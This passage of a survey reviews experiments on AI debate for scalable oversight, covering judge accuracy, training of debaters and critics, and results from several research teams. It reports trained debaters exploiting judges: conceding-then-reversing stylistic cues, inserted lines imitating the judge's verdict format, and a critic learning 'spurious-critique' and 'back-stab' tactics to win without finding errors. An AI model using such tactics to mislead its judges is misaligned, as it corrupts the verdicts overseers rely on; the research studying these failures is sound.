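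Each debater wrote four speeches per turn, and Gemini Pro 1.5 picked the most persuasive. The researchers dropped the placeholder argument partly because they had no access to the debater's log probabilities, and partly because they thought it more principled to compare the speeches with one another. They used the debater model rather than the judge to score the speeches because they expected it to be the better evaluator.

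On the tasks with a hidden text, debate beat both consultancy and the unaided judge, except when Gemma 7B was judging. Giving the judge the text worked better still, for every judge. The advantage over an unaided judge largely disappeared on the text tasks with nothing hidden:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering unaided |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | no significant difference (p = 0.1) |
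| Gemini Pro 1.5 | worse |

Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle rows the most informative, because Gemma 7B may be too weak to follow a debate and Gemini Pro 1.5 is as strong as the debaters. That leaves one small gain, which is weak evidence given how many comparisons the study made. The difference on the image task was not significant (p = 0.11). Debate beat consultancy throughout, but the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time.

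The researchers read 12 debates about logic puzzles that Gemini Pro 1.5 had misjudged and traced 11 of the errors to the judge's faulty logic. In many of these debates, the honest side had correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge didn't use that information.

When Kenton and colleagues went from one sample to four, debaters became more persuasive, but judge accuracy didn't noticeably improve. Best-of-4 is mild optimization pressure, because by the formula in the previous section it moves a model at most 0.64 nats from its starting point, compared with 1.8 for best-of-16. The scorer also differed from most of the judges, a mismatch that had weakened the effect of best-of-N for Khan and colleagues. When Kenton and colleagues compared different models, stronger debaters were associated with somewhat higher judge accuracy, mainly on the tasks with a hidden text.

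They also examined open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it would have given unprompted and the other must oppose it. The first debater's answer was correct on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of other text questions and 71% of image questions. In open consultancy, where a single model argues for its own choice, judges found it about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent made judges slightly less likely to accept correct answers but much more likely to reject wrong ones. These results are more relevant to training than those with assigned sides, because a judge who accepts a model's mistakes would reward them.

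A debater choosing among candidate arguments does not always have to pick the top-scoring one. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, treat debate as a repeated game with an immense number of possible moves. They consider a procedure that can find the best reply to everything the opponent has played so far. Always using that exact reply cannot, in general, guarantee good long-run results with a practical amount of computation, but adding random noise to the scores before choosing can. In a small debate experiment, they tried two ways of adding noise, which improved the outcome in some scenarios.

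### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied what a judge needs from a debate when it can already see everything, using prompted debaters as proposer and critic. The critic first decides whether it agrees with the proposer's solution and then defends that view, so neither debater has to argue for something it rejects. A weaker judge then decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the proposer argues for its solution without a critic.

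The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new one. Both have automatic answer checks, which the researchers used to score the judge by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. For each class of solution, correct or incorrect, F1 combines the share of the judge's labels for that class that are right with the share of the class that the judge finds. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 0.41, because it finds none of the incorrect ones.

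Debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of the five debater-judge pairings and had no detectable effect in the other two. In the table, the solve rate is how often each model solves the problems on its own. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge checked the solution for itself.

| Task | Debater → judge | Solve rates | Change in macro-F1, debate vs consultancy | Judge checked: consultancy → debate |
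|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 → Opus 4.5 | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 points (p = 0.23) | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 points (p = 0.93) | 67% → 53% |

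The gain in the first row falls to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt, mostly because consultancy improves. Elasky and colleagues consider the smaller figure more reliable. Extra computation does not seem to explain the benefit on the programming problems, since replacing the critic with a second independent consultant did not close the gap.

Where debate helped, it mainly reduced how often judges approved wrong solutions. That rate fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while the rate at which judges rejected correct solutions stayed about the same. For example, a critic could point to an input on which a program fails, and the judge could then work through it. This matters for training because approving a wrong solution rewards a mistake, which is worse than withholding a reward from a correct one.

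Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic offers a "usable advantage", which has two parts:

1. The critic must be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge is when it sees only the problem and the solution.
2. The judge must treat the critic's statements as claims to check, not as testimony to summarise.

In every pairing, the debater model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, but this wasn't enough for debate to help. Debate had no effect in two pairings, where the critic checked solutions little or no better than the judge, with a slightly negative gap for gpt-oss and a gap of 0.7 points for the smaller Qwen pairing. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw the critic's view came within 3 points of the critic's own macro-F1, so the critic's ability roughly determined how well the judge did.

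The second part fits the misjudged logic puzzles, where the judge got the answer wrong even though the honest debater had found the flaw. It also helps explain the sharp drop for gpt-oss in the table. Its judge checked most solutions when it heard only the proposer, but when a critic joined, it tended to report what the two sides had said.

This condition is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings can support a hypothesis but not establish a law. Both parts of the condition failed in the same two pairings, so the data can't show whether either part would be enough alone. The puzzles are also much harder than the programming problems, so it is hard to separate the critic's advantage from general differences in capability. The researchers derived the condition from the same five pairings it explains, so it still needs to be tested on new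 ones.

Rebuttals had no measurable value. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening view reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. Kenton and colleagues also found no significant difference between one round and three. The exchange of arguments is central to the theory of debate, but it has contributed little when the debaters are untrained. Elasky and colleagues limit their conclusion to labelling answers at test time, since rebuttals might still be useful during training.

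### Human judges and weaker model judges

The previous experiment used only models as judges. Carro and colleagues compared model judges with human judges on subjects outside the humans' expertise. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, including supersonic passenger flight. A judge who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will tend to believe that American policy in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market.

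Claude Opus 4.5 defended both statements in each pair over three rounds, with speeches of at most 100 words. Judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. The experimenters arranged for about half the judges to begin with the true general belief about the topic and half with the false one. The judge models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.2, and the experimenters gave some of them prior beliefs as well.

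Debate raised the accuracy of individual human judges from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while consultancy barely changed it, from 51.3% to 48.8%. Groups of human judges with weighted votes did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. These improvements began from a low starting point, and 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

Results for model judges were mixed. Without implanted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.068). Most settings showed no gain comparable to that of human judges, and adding more model judges did not significantly help. When similar models discussed a debate as a group, a minority switched to the majority's answer more often when the minority was right than when it was wrong.

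The contrast between people and models is suggestive, but people began below chance and so had much more to correct than the unconditioned models, which already answered about 85% of the questions correctly. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit for people carried over to related questions that the debate had not covered. Accuracy on those questions rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so the increase does not statistically support the claim.

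### What the verdicts measured

The studies in this section measured how well a judge decides after reading a debate by models that were not trained on the judge's decisions. Khan and colleagues fine-tuned one debater, GPT-3.5-Turbo, but on arguments written by people, so it learned to imitate human debaters and received no reward for persuading a judge. The critics that Elasky and colleagues prompted would have written the same criticisms whether or not the judge believed them. Experiments that train debaters on a judge's verdicts are needed to test whether accuracy still rises with persuasiveness under that training.

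## Debaters trained to defend an assigned answer

Two studies, from 2023 and 2024, used a judge's verdicts to train debaters on the same kind of reading question as the earlier work. Each debater defended an assigned side. In both studies, training made the debaters better at winning, and judges became more accurate, but in the first study the researcher was also training the judge.

### Claude 2 and a judge in training

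In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) asked whether models at the level of Claude 2, then Anthropic's current model, were good enough for research on debate. Each side gave one opening statement without seeing the other's, because in earlier attempts at Anthropic the models had failed to engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds. A debater could therefore answer only the objections it expected. Software checked each quotation against the story, and the judge was told to trust only quotations that passed. Radhakrishnan used 1,586 questions for training and 500 for testing.

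Best-of-N sampling served as a preliminary approximation to self-play that took little compute. As in Khan and colleagues' study, the judge scored each of the debater's N arguments next to a placeholder for the opponent's argument. Comparing N arguments for one side with N for the other would have approximated self-play more closely, but it would have taken much more compute. Elo ratings rose with N. Radhakrishnan agreed with a reader that this was mainly a sanity check, because the same judge chose both the arguments and the winners.

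Training used PPO. One model wrote an argument for each side, the judge read both, and the two sides received opposite rewards:

reward for A = ℓ(A) − ℓ(B)

reward for B = ℓ(B) − ℓ(A)

Here ℓ is the judge's logit for an answer, a raw score that the model converts into a probability. The difference between the two logits is the logarithm of the odds, so when the judge is 88% sure of A, the debater for A gets a reward of 2 and the debater for B gets −2. Log odds have no upper limit, so even a debater that always wins can increase its reward by making the judge more certain. Moving the judge from 99% to 99.9% adds as much reward as moving it from 50% to 91%. The first runs added a score from a preference model, which predicts what responses people like, but later runs worked about as well without it.

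Training raised the debaters' Elo ratings, and best-of-N sampling from the trained model raised them further. The strongest debater combined 50 steps of training with best-of-16. Because selection helped, the trained model's arguments must still have varied in how well they persuaded the judge, so 50 steps had left room for improvement. Radhakrishnan read about 30 debates without knowing which model had written them, and judged that the debater was learning to find better evidence and ways to argue for its side.

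### Why the judge became more accurate

During the same run, Radhakrishnan trained the judge on the correct answers. A "blind" judge, which saw only the question and the two options, trained on the same questions.

| Judge's training step | Accuracy after reading the debate | Accuracy of the blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The judge that read debates increased its lead over the blind judge from 5.9 points to 10.7. The blind judge memorised answers to the training questions but got no better on new ones, so the other judge's improvement did not come from learning to guess from the wording of the options.

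However, the rise from 73.1% to 77.7% does not measure the effect of training the debaters. Each figure in the middle column averages all the debaters in the study, trained and untrained, and only the judge changes from row to row. A judge that learns from an answer key can improve even if the arguments stay the same. Training the debaters may have helped indirectly by giving the judge better arguments to learn from, but these figures cannot separate that effect from the effect of training the judge.

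Isolating the debaters' contribution requires holding the judge fixed and varying the debater. Radhakrishnan also made this comparison and found no strong relation between the debaters' Elo rating and judge accuracy. He attributes this to the models' limited capability and does not treat it as clear evidence against debate. Accuracy depended heavily on how evenly matched the debaters were, although the step-50 judge handled mismatches notably better than earlier judges.

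In one published debate, the judge had to decide whether a building in a story is a time machine factory or a prison. A character named Dan guides another, Blote, to the building. The debater arguing for the factory quotes Dan finding "Time, Incorporated" in a directory, and Blote remarking on arrival that this must be the assembly area. These quotations are genuine, but the building is a prison. The other debater quotes Dan saying "This is where they do time", along with a description of a barred door. The software that checked quotations marked that passage as unverified, which it did even for harmless copying errors. The check therefore let through misleading evidence and cast doubt on the most important honest evidence.

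In the first runs, when the judge was not yet being trained, the debater also learned to exploit the judge's stylistic preferences. It began its arguments for wrong answers by conceding that the correct answer might seem right at first glance, then claimed that a closer look favoured the other one. Radhakrishnan reports that training the judge in parallel solved the problem. This probably worked because a judge trained with an answer key could learn that the debater used such phrasing mainly to defend wrong answers.

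Debate is meant for questions without an answer key, so this remedy will not always be available. Radhakrishnan proposed training the judge on tasks with known answers, then freezing it and training debaters on a new task. In that second stage, debaters would again be trained to win a frozen judge's verdict, as in the runs that produced the stylistic cues.

### A fixed judge and a small debater

Arnesen and colleagues kept the judge fixed while they trained the debaters, so any change in accuracy between checkpoints had to come from the debaters. In each two-turn debate, both sides wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech after reading both openings. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, named a winner and gave a probability.

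The researchers fine-tuned this judge before training any debaters. The standard model's probabilities were badly overconfident, and it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although consultants defended the right answer only half the time. The researchers trained it on 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts from Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues, using human judges' verdicts as labels. About 10% of those verdicts may have been wrong. Human verdicts are closer to real use than Radhakrishnan's answer key, since people could give them on questions whose answers nobody knows.

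Fine-tuning also made the judge harder to trick. *NYU Debate Training Update* (Arnesen, 2024) describes the team's earlier experiments with one-turn debates, in which the researchers tested two additions to the dishonest debater's speech. One was a sentence that restated the question together with the debater's own answer, and the other was a line that imitated the format of the judge's verdict. Each raised the standard model's error rate by 10 percentage points, but neither affected the fine-tuned judge. A debater might have discovered such tricks during training, so fine-tuning the judge beforehand removed at least two easy ways to exploit it.

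The debater was a long-context version of Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Before any training on verdicts, it learned to imitate 2,574 existing debate speeches. People had written 564 of them, and the other 2,010 came from Khan and colleagues' best-of-32 GPT-4-Turbo debater.

### The modified loss

Ordinary DPO uses only the information that one speech beat another. Arnesen and colleagues also wanted to use the margin. For two speeches *y*₀ and *y*₁ that defend the same side of the same question, they turned the judge's scores into a target preference:

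*P* = σ(γ*r*(*y*₀) − γ*r*(*y*₁))

The reward *r* is the judge's expected confidence in the debater's side at the end of the debate, and γ determines how strongly a difference in reward counts. The model's own implied preference, *P*π, is the σ term of the ordinary DPO loss, with *y*₀ replacing the winning speech and *y*₁ replacing the losing one.

Training minimises the cross-entropy between the two, plus a small extra term:

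loss = −*P* log *P*π − (1 − *P*) log(1 − *P*π) + α × (imitation loss on the better speech)

The researchers set γ = 7, β = 0.5 and α = 0.005 for debate. The extra term pushes up the probability of the better speech, which DPO alone does not guarantee.

If two speeches earn 0.8 and 0.7, the target preference for the better one is 67%. If they earn 0.9 and 0.3, it is 98.5%. Ordinary DPO would use a target of 100% in both cases and keep increasing the better speech's probability relative to the worse one's. Without its small extra term, the modified loss is lowest when this relative probability has grown by a factor of exp(γ(*r*(*y*₀) − *r*(*y*₁))/β), which is about 4 for a reward difference of 0.1. The KL-regularised optimum described earlier gives the same factor with a penalty of 0.5/7, or about 0.07. An actual training run may not reach it.

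The researchers also tried rewarding log odds, as Radhakrishnan had, and the logarithm of the judge's confidence. Debaters trained with these rewards beat one trained with ordinary DPO in 71% and 67% of debates, respectively, but won 42% and 41% against a debater rewarded with plain confidence. The plain confidence reward barely rises when the judge moves from 99% to 99.9%, which may be why it worked better, though the paper does not test this explanation.

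### Branching debates

To get pairs of speeches with scores, Arnesen and colleagues branched each debate:

1. They pick one side as the target. The model writes two opening speeches for the target and one for its opponent.
2. They combine each of the target's openings with the opponent's, which gives two versions of the debate.
3. In each version, the target writes two second speeches and the opponent writes one. This makes four complete transcripts.
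4. The judge scores all four. A second speech receives the score of its own transcript, and an opening receives the average of the two transcripts that contain it.

Suppose the judge's confidence in the target is 0.7 and 0.5 in the transcripts with the first opening, and 0.6 and 0.2 in those with the second. The openings then have average scores of 0.6 and 0.4, and the target preference for the first is 80%. Khan and colleagues' best-of-N debaters chose their speeches against a placeholder, whereas here each opening is scored after a real opponent has replied to it.

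Each branched debate yields three pairs, one of openings and two of second speeches. A round of training adds 7,512 pairs, with both sides of 1,252 questions as targets. After the first round, the newly trained model generated the pairs for the second. The researchers then combined the two sets and trained again from the imitation stage. To save memory, they trained low-rank adapters, which are small sets of added weights, and kept the model's original weights fixed.

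### Accuracy and debating skill

The test used 433 questions from the HARD subset. Each pair of debaters argued every question twice, swapping sides, and the debater with the higher average confidence from the judge won. The fully trained debater beat the model from the imitation stage 82.5% of the time.

When each debater argued against a copy of itself, judge accuracy was 4 percentage points higher for the fully trained debater than for the imitation-stage model (p < 10⁻⁶). The judge had never trained on these debaters' speeches, and the debaters received no reward for helping it find the right answer. The trend held for questions the debater found easy and for those it found hard. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the gain, but the checkpoints all come from one training run, and another run might give a larger or smaller gain. Judge accuracy showed a similar upward trend for a separate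 debater trained on one-turn debates.

The researchers trained consultants in the same way. The judge sided with the imitation-stage consultant 36% of the time and with the fully trained one about half the time, but the judge's accuracy showed no clear trend. In Khan and colleagues' study, by contrast, accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive. The results may differ because fine-tuning had removed this judge's tendency to agree with whoever was speaking.

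Arnesen and colleagues also tested their consultants in two stronger formats, each with one consultant per answer. In ensembled consultancy, the judge reads the two consultants' arguments separately, and the researchers average the results. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' arguments together, but neither consultant sees what the other wrote.

| Format | All questions | Easy questions | Hard questions |
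|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

These figures are averages over the training checkpoints. A question counts as easy if the imitation-stage debater picked the right answer when it could choose which side to defend.

Debate leads single consultancy by nine points. Seven of those points come from letting the judge compare both cases, and the other two depend on training against an opponent or replying to one. This two-point lead over double consultancy comes almost entirely from the hard questions, where debate is ahead by 3.7 points, compared with 0.3 on the easy ones. The gap was probably wider late in training, because accuracy rose for debate but not for double consultancy.

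### What the debaters learned

The fully trained debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than those of the imitation-stage model. Consultants, by contrast, quoted 70% less, although that trend was barely significant. In the final consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted material was repeated from its first. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an unsupported claim looks worse next to a well-supported one, so training against an opponent discourages low-effort strategies such as repetition.

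They also tested both kinds of model with an unmodified GPT-4o as the judge, which had played no part in training. Across checkpoints, debaters' win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants. The debaters had therefore learned ways of persuading that worked on another judge, while part of what the consultants learned worked only on the judge they had trained on. The debaters' high correlation is good evidence that they weren't exploiting one judge's quirks. It is weaker evidence that they weren't exploiting judges at all, because OpenAI made both judges, and a trick that worked on any biases they may share would also produce a high correlation.

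### Evidence or refutation

In theory, a lie loses a debate because the opponent can expose it. Arnesen and colleagues found little sign of this. Judges were about as accurate after one-turn debates, where neither debater can reply to the other, as after two-turn debates. The transcripts do contain rebuttals. For example, in the debate about the travelling family, the debater who says they are missionaries accuses the other of misreading the grandfather's remark about money. But such replies hardly seemed to affect the verdicts, either because the debaters refuted badly or because the judge ignored good refutations. Elasky and colleagues later found that rebuttals added nothing with prompted debaters either, so the limited training in the earlier study had not made rebuttals matter.

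The one-turn experiments do show a benefit from training against an opponent. With only one turn, debate and double consultancy are identical at test time, since the judge reads one speech for each answer and neither debater has seen the other's. They differ only in training, where a debater learns from verdicts on two competing speeches and a consultant learns from verdicts on its own speech alone. Judges were equally accurate with both at the start of training. In the second half of training, they were more accurate with every debate checkpoint than with any consultancy checkpoint, and the difference was significant for all but the final consultancy checkpoint. This comparison is the study's best evidence for debate as a training method, because the test format cannot explain the gap.

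The team did not find this gap in its earlier experiments. In Arnesen's July update, double consultancy was as accurate as one-turn debate (p = 0.38), and accuracy rose with skill at almost the same rate in both. Those experiments compared four models, based on Llama 2 and Mixtral, at four values of N. Only one of the four had been trained with DPO, so most of the variation in skill came from other sources. The later experiment tests the effect of training more directly, but the team has so far found the benefit in only one of its two attempts.

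More quotation probably explains much of the rise in accuracy. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage on this task weakens when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that some of the gain comes from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking of arguments. The difference between the two training studies fits this explanation. Radhakrishnan's debaters quoted roughly the same amount throughout training, and judge accuracy did not clearly follow their skill. Arnesen and colleagues' debaters nearly doubled their quotation, and accuracy rose. The studies also differed in their models, judges, questions and training methods, so this comparison only suggests a cause.

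If the gain comes from evidence, it may not carry over to tasks where the judge can see everything the debaters see. Arnesen and colleagues acknowledge that unequal access to a text may be a poor substitute for the gap in reasoning ability that future supervisors will face. In their experiment, the judge was probably generally more capable than the debaters, because it was built from GPT-4-Turbo and the debater model had 8 billion parameters. In the July update, Arnesen reports that weaker judges had made too many errors to be useful. The study therefore shows a strong judge learning from weaker models that have read a text it has not read.

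### Two rounds of self-play

The self-play in training was also limited. Arnesen and colleagues' training data contain only two generations of opponent, the imitation-stage model and the model after one round of DPO. They did not collect a third round of data, so they did not test whether an opponent could learn to exploit the final debater's habits or whether the debater could find new weaknesses in the judge.

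The absence of obvious judge exploitation in Arnesen and colleagues' study is weak evidence about longer training. Radhakrishnan's debater found stylistic cues that worked on its untrained judge during initial reinforcement learning experiments. Arnesen and colleagues' better-calibrated judge may have been harder to exploit, or two rounds of training on stored pairs may not have given the debater enough opportunity to learn how. They also mention that stronger models might learn to make obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater builds a case so long and complicated that the honest side cannot point to a simple flaw. An 8-billion-parameter model debating short stories for two turns is unlikely to do this.

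### What assigned sides leave out

In both experiments, the prompt told the debater which answer to defend, so training changed only the probability of a speech given a question and a side. Neither experiment trained a model to choose the right answer. Every preference pair in Arnesen and colleagues' data contains two speeches for the same side, so their loss never compares a speech for the true answer with one for the false answer. Radhakrishnan's reward did favour whichever answer won, but the model could respond only by arguing better for its assigned answer, not by switching sides.

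Training might still change the model's own answers as a side effect. A debater that gets better at finding evidence might also get better at answering questions about the story. Win rates and judge accuracy would not reveal this. When Arnesen and colleagues let the imitation-stage debater choose which answer to defend, it chose the correct one 66% of the time. They used this result to sort the questions by difficulty. Running the same test before and after debate training would show whether the model's own answers had improved. In a July update, Arnesen raises this as a question for anyone interested in debate as an alignment method.

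Michael (2024), one of the study's co-authors, makes the same distinction in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. He says that the work so far makes the supervisor more accurate, while the aim is to train models that are more accurate themselves. He adds that it is unclear how to choose between two wrong answers in a way that pushes a model in the right direction. This problem can arise when a model proposes its own answers, but the reading task avoids it because the experimenters supply the two options and one is always right.

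Assigning sides also means that debaters spend half of their training defending false answers. In the 2018 proposal, a debater that keeps losing with false answers can switch to true ones, but a debater with an assigned side can only learn to defend the false answer more persuasively. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that language models persuade better when they defend positions that match their prior beliefs, even though their arguments against those beliefs scored higher for quality in direct comparisons. If the true side wins partly for this reason, practice on the false side might shrink its initial lead. That lead did not shrink over Arnesen and colleagues' two rounds, since judge accuracy rose.

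One argument for still assigning sides is that a scheming model (one that secretly pursues its own goals) might always choose the answer that suits it, and an assigned opponent ensures that the judge hears the alternative. In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) responds that even such a model can safely choose its own answer if developers train it to make its answers and justifications as convincing as possible. This works only if the judge finds correct answers more convincing than incorrect ones, and still does as the model learns what convinces the judge. Testing that requires debate training in which the model proposes its own answer, as in the 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues.

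## Debate training in which answers improved while judging got worse

In 2026 two teams each trained a proposer, which chose its own answer, and a critic, with proposer accuracy as the main outcome. In the experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), the proposers became more accurate during training, while the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who describe that experiment as concurrent with their own, found that their judge stayed reliable for much longer, partly because they limited the length of critiques.

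### One proposal and one critic

Wells and colleagues hope that debate can help train AI systems to do alignment research. These systems would do tasks like interpreting a set of results or designing experiments to test a hypothesis. Such tasks don't come with a list of possible answers, so an experimenter cannot assign each debater one to defend. The debate has to start from an answer that a debater has written.

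Two copies of a model, each asked to write a solution and argue about which was better, often produced essentially the same solution when they weren't assigned sides. They then agreed with each other or argued about details that didn't matter. Wells and colleagues found it easier to get real disagreement by making one copy the critic.

In the two-turn version of the protocol, the proposer writes a solution and the critic responds. The four-turn version adds a reply from the proposer and a second response from the critic. Each debater reasons privately before its first turn. The game is zero-sum, so the critic gains whenever the judge rejects the solution, even if the solution is correct.

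The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model. The judge was the weaker Llama 3.1 8B in one set of runs and the debater model itself in another. The questions came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. The judge's weights stayed fixed, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

Wells and colleagues used two single-player runs as reference points. They expected open consultancy, in which the judge hears no critic, to give a floor, because the weak judge's verdicts would be noisy and the consultant might learn to exploit them. They expected RLVR with an answer key to give a ceiling.

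### What one training step involves

Each training step used 512 debates, eight on each of 64 questions. The researchers compared each proposer's reward with the average proposer reward on the same question, and did the same for critics.

If the critic wins seven of the eight debates on a question, and a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, the proposer's average reward is 0.125. Its one accepted solution scores 0.875 above that average, and each rejected solution scores 0.125 below it. Each winning critique scores 0.125 above the critic's own average. If both roles shared an average of 0.5, each winning critique would score 0.5 above it and each rejected solution 0.5 below. Training would then strongly reinforce almost everything the critic wrote and discourage almost everything the proposer wrote, only because critics were winning.

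The model could write at most 768 tokens at a time, including its private reasoning. Wells and colleagues estimate that a step of four-turn debate cost about $2.50, or about $250 for a run of 100 steps. Running four set-ups three times each would cost about $3,000. For the published results, they ran each set-up once, with a single random seed.

### Better proposals and worse verdicts

Proposer accuracy on held-out questions rose in every run. With the weak Llama judge, both debate protocols ended between consultancy and RLVR, as the researchers had predicted. With the stronger Qwen judge, the four runs did not clearly differ in accuracy. That judge could already classify solutions almost perfectly at the start of training, so a critic had little to add.

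Judge accuracy fell as answers improved. In the four-turn run with the Llama judge, it dropped sharply after about 50 steps, mostly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The Qwen judge also rejected more correct solutions over the four-turn run, but the increase was slower and smaller.

The transcripts show that the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, insisting, for example, that a solution was incomplete or fell short of a proof. In the four-turn version, it also learned to agree at first that the solution looked correct and then denounce it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. Wells and colleagues call the first strategy "spurious-critique" and the second "back-stab".

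Both are forms of judge exploitation, because the critic wins without finding an error. In this experiment the opponent exploited the judge, although one argument for debate is that a strong opponent should make it harder for a model to exploit its judge.

The back-stab strategy also made later turns important, which they were not when Elasky and colleagues prompted their debaters. Wells and colleagues' critic learned to make its opening misleading and to win with its last turn. The two experiments used different models and tasks, but the contrast suggests that training can make a harmless turn harmful.

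### How the proposer can learn from a judge that rejects most correct answers

A proposer can improve even when the judge usually rejects its correct solutions, because training depends on the difference between the rewards for correct and wrong solutions, not on how high those rewards are.

Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, and each accepted solution gets a reward of 1. The average reward is then 0.20 for a correct solution and 0.05 for a wrong one. If 60% of the solutions are correct, the average over all solutions is 0.14. Correct solutions score 0.06 above that average and wrong ones 0.09 below it, so training still makes correct solutions more likely.

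In this example, the judge is right only half the time:

judge accuracy = 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.50

If the proposer improves until 80% of its solutions are correct and the acceptance rates stay the same, judge accuracy falls to 35%, because the judge is bad at recognising correct solutions and there are now more of them. The proposer's progress can thus cause some of the decline in judge accuracy. It cannot fully explain Wells and colleagues' result, because the share of correct solutions that the judge rejected also rose.

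The critic's success does make it harder for the proposer to learn. If the judge had accepted 90% of correct solutions and 25% of wrong ones before the critic learned to exploit it, the difference in average reward between correct and wrong solutions would have been 0.65 instead of 0.15. It takes roughly ten times as many debates to detect the smaller difference as clearly. With an average acceptance rate of 14%, the judge would also reject all eight solutions in about 30% of groups. The proposer learns nothing from those groups, because every solution gets the same reward.

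The difference could also disappear or reverse. If the critic became so persuasive that the judge accepted correct and wrong solutions equally rarely, the proposer would no longer learn which were correct. If the judge came to accept wrong solutions more often than correct ones, training would make the proposer worse. Neither happened in Wells and colleagues' runs, but the protocol does not rule out either in a longer run.

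*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) defines two counts that help describe this result. The number of mistakes is how often the proposer's answer is wrong over a series of debates, and the proposer's loss is how often the judge rules against its answer. If both debaters know exactly how the judge decides and play optimally, the proposer always gives the correct answer and always wins, so both counts are zero. Earlier theory could therefore treat winning debates as equivalent to giving correct answers. Wells and colleagues' proposer made fewer mistakes even as the judge increasingly ruled against its correct answers.

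### Whether the critic's dishonesty matters

Wells and colleagues consider the argument that a dishonest critic may be acceptable if developers only want good proposals and never run the debate after training. They still say the exploitation of the judge may be their most important observation.

This is worrying because, under self-play, the model that writes the proposals has also practised misleading a judge. If the judge accepted fewer solutions over time, developers without an answer key could not tell from the verdicts whether the solutions were getting worse or the critic was getting more persuasive. They also could not safely use the trained critic to check the model's answers later.

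The researchers blame two features of the protocol. The critic always gains from persuading the judge that the solution is wrong, never from being honest, and it speaks last in both versions. They expect the same problem with other models and tasks because the stronger judge only slowed it.

They distinguish these features from the prompts and starting weights, which determine where a run begins but may matter less as training continues. The critic learned to mislead even though the debaters' prompts included a note about seeking the truth. This is consistent with prompts mattering less over time, although the researchers did not test what happens without the note.

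Wells and colleagues suggest penalising the critic heavily if the proposer can show that a critique is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements simultaneously. Simultaneous statements would remove the advantage of speaking last but would not reward the critic for honesty. The penalty would discourage dishonest critiques more directly, but someone would have to decide whether a critique was spurious, and this judge was already failing at a similar task. The researchers say it is unclear whether such changes would make the protocol robust or only expose subtler failures.

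### How much the experiment supports

Wells and colleagues present the rise in proposer accuracy as early evidence that debate can work, not as proof that it beats other methods. They say the pattern was consistent with their other experiments, but the published comparison has only one run for each set-up. They were also hoping for a positive result and spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts, which may have widened the gap between debate and consultancy. They did little to improve the Llama judge's prompt, and a better one might have made the judge harder to exploit.

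The experiment also lacks some important controls, including a run in which the proposer trains against a fixed critic. Without that run, the results cannot show whether the proposer benefited from the critic's training or just from having a critic.

Kenton and colleagues point out that Qwen3-30B-A3B had already largely mastered MATH, both as a solver and as a judge of solutions. They think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. If so, some of the improvement may come from learning to solve familiar problems in fewer tokens, which would also help explain why accuracy rose even in consultancy. The limit is less of a problem for comparing the protocols, since it applied to all of them.

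The decline in judge accuracy is better supported than debate's lead over consultancy, because the decline appeared with both judges and the transcripts show the tactics that caused it. A single run is enough to show that debate training can teach a critic to exploit a judge, but not how often this will happen.

### Prover–estimator debate

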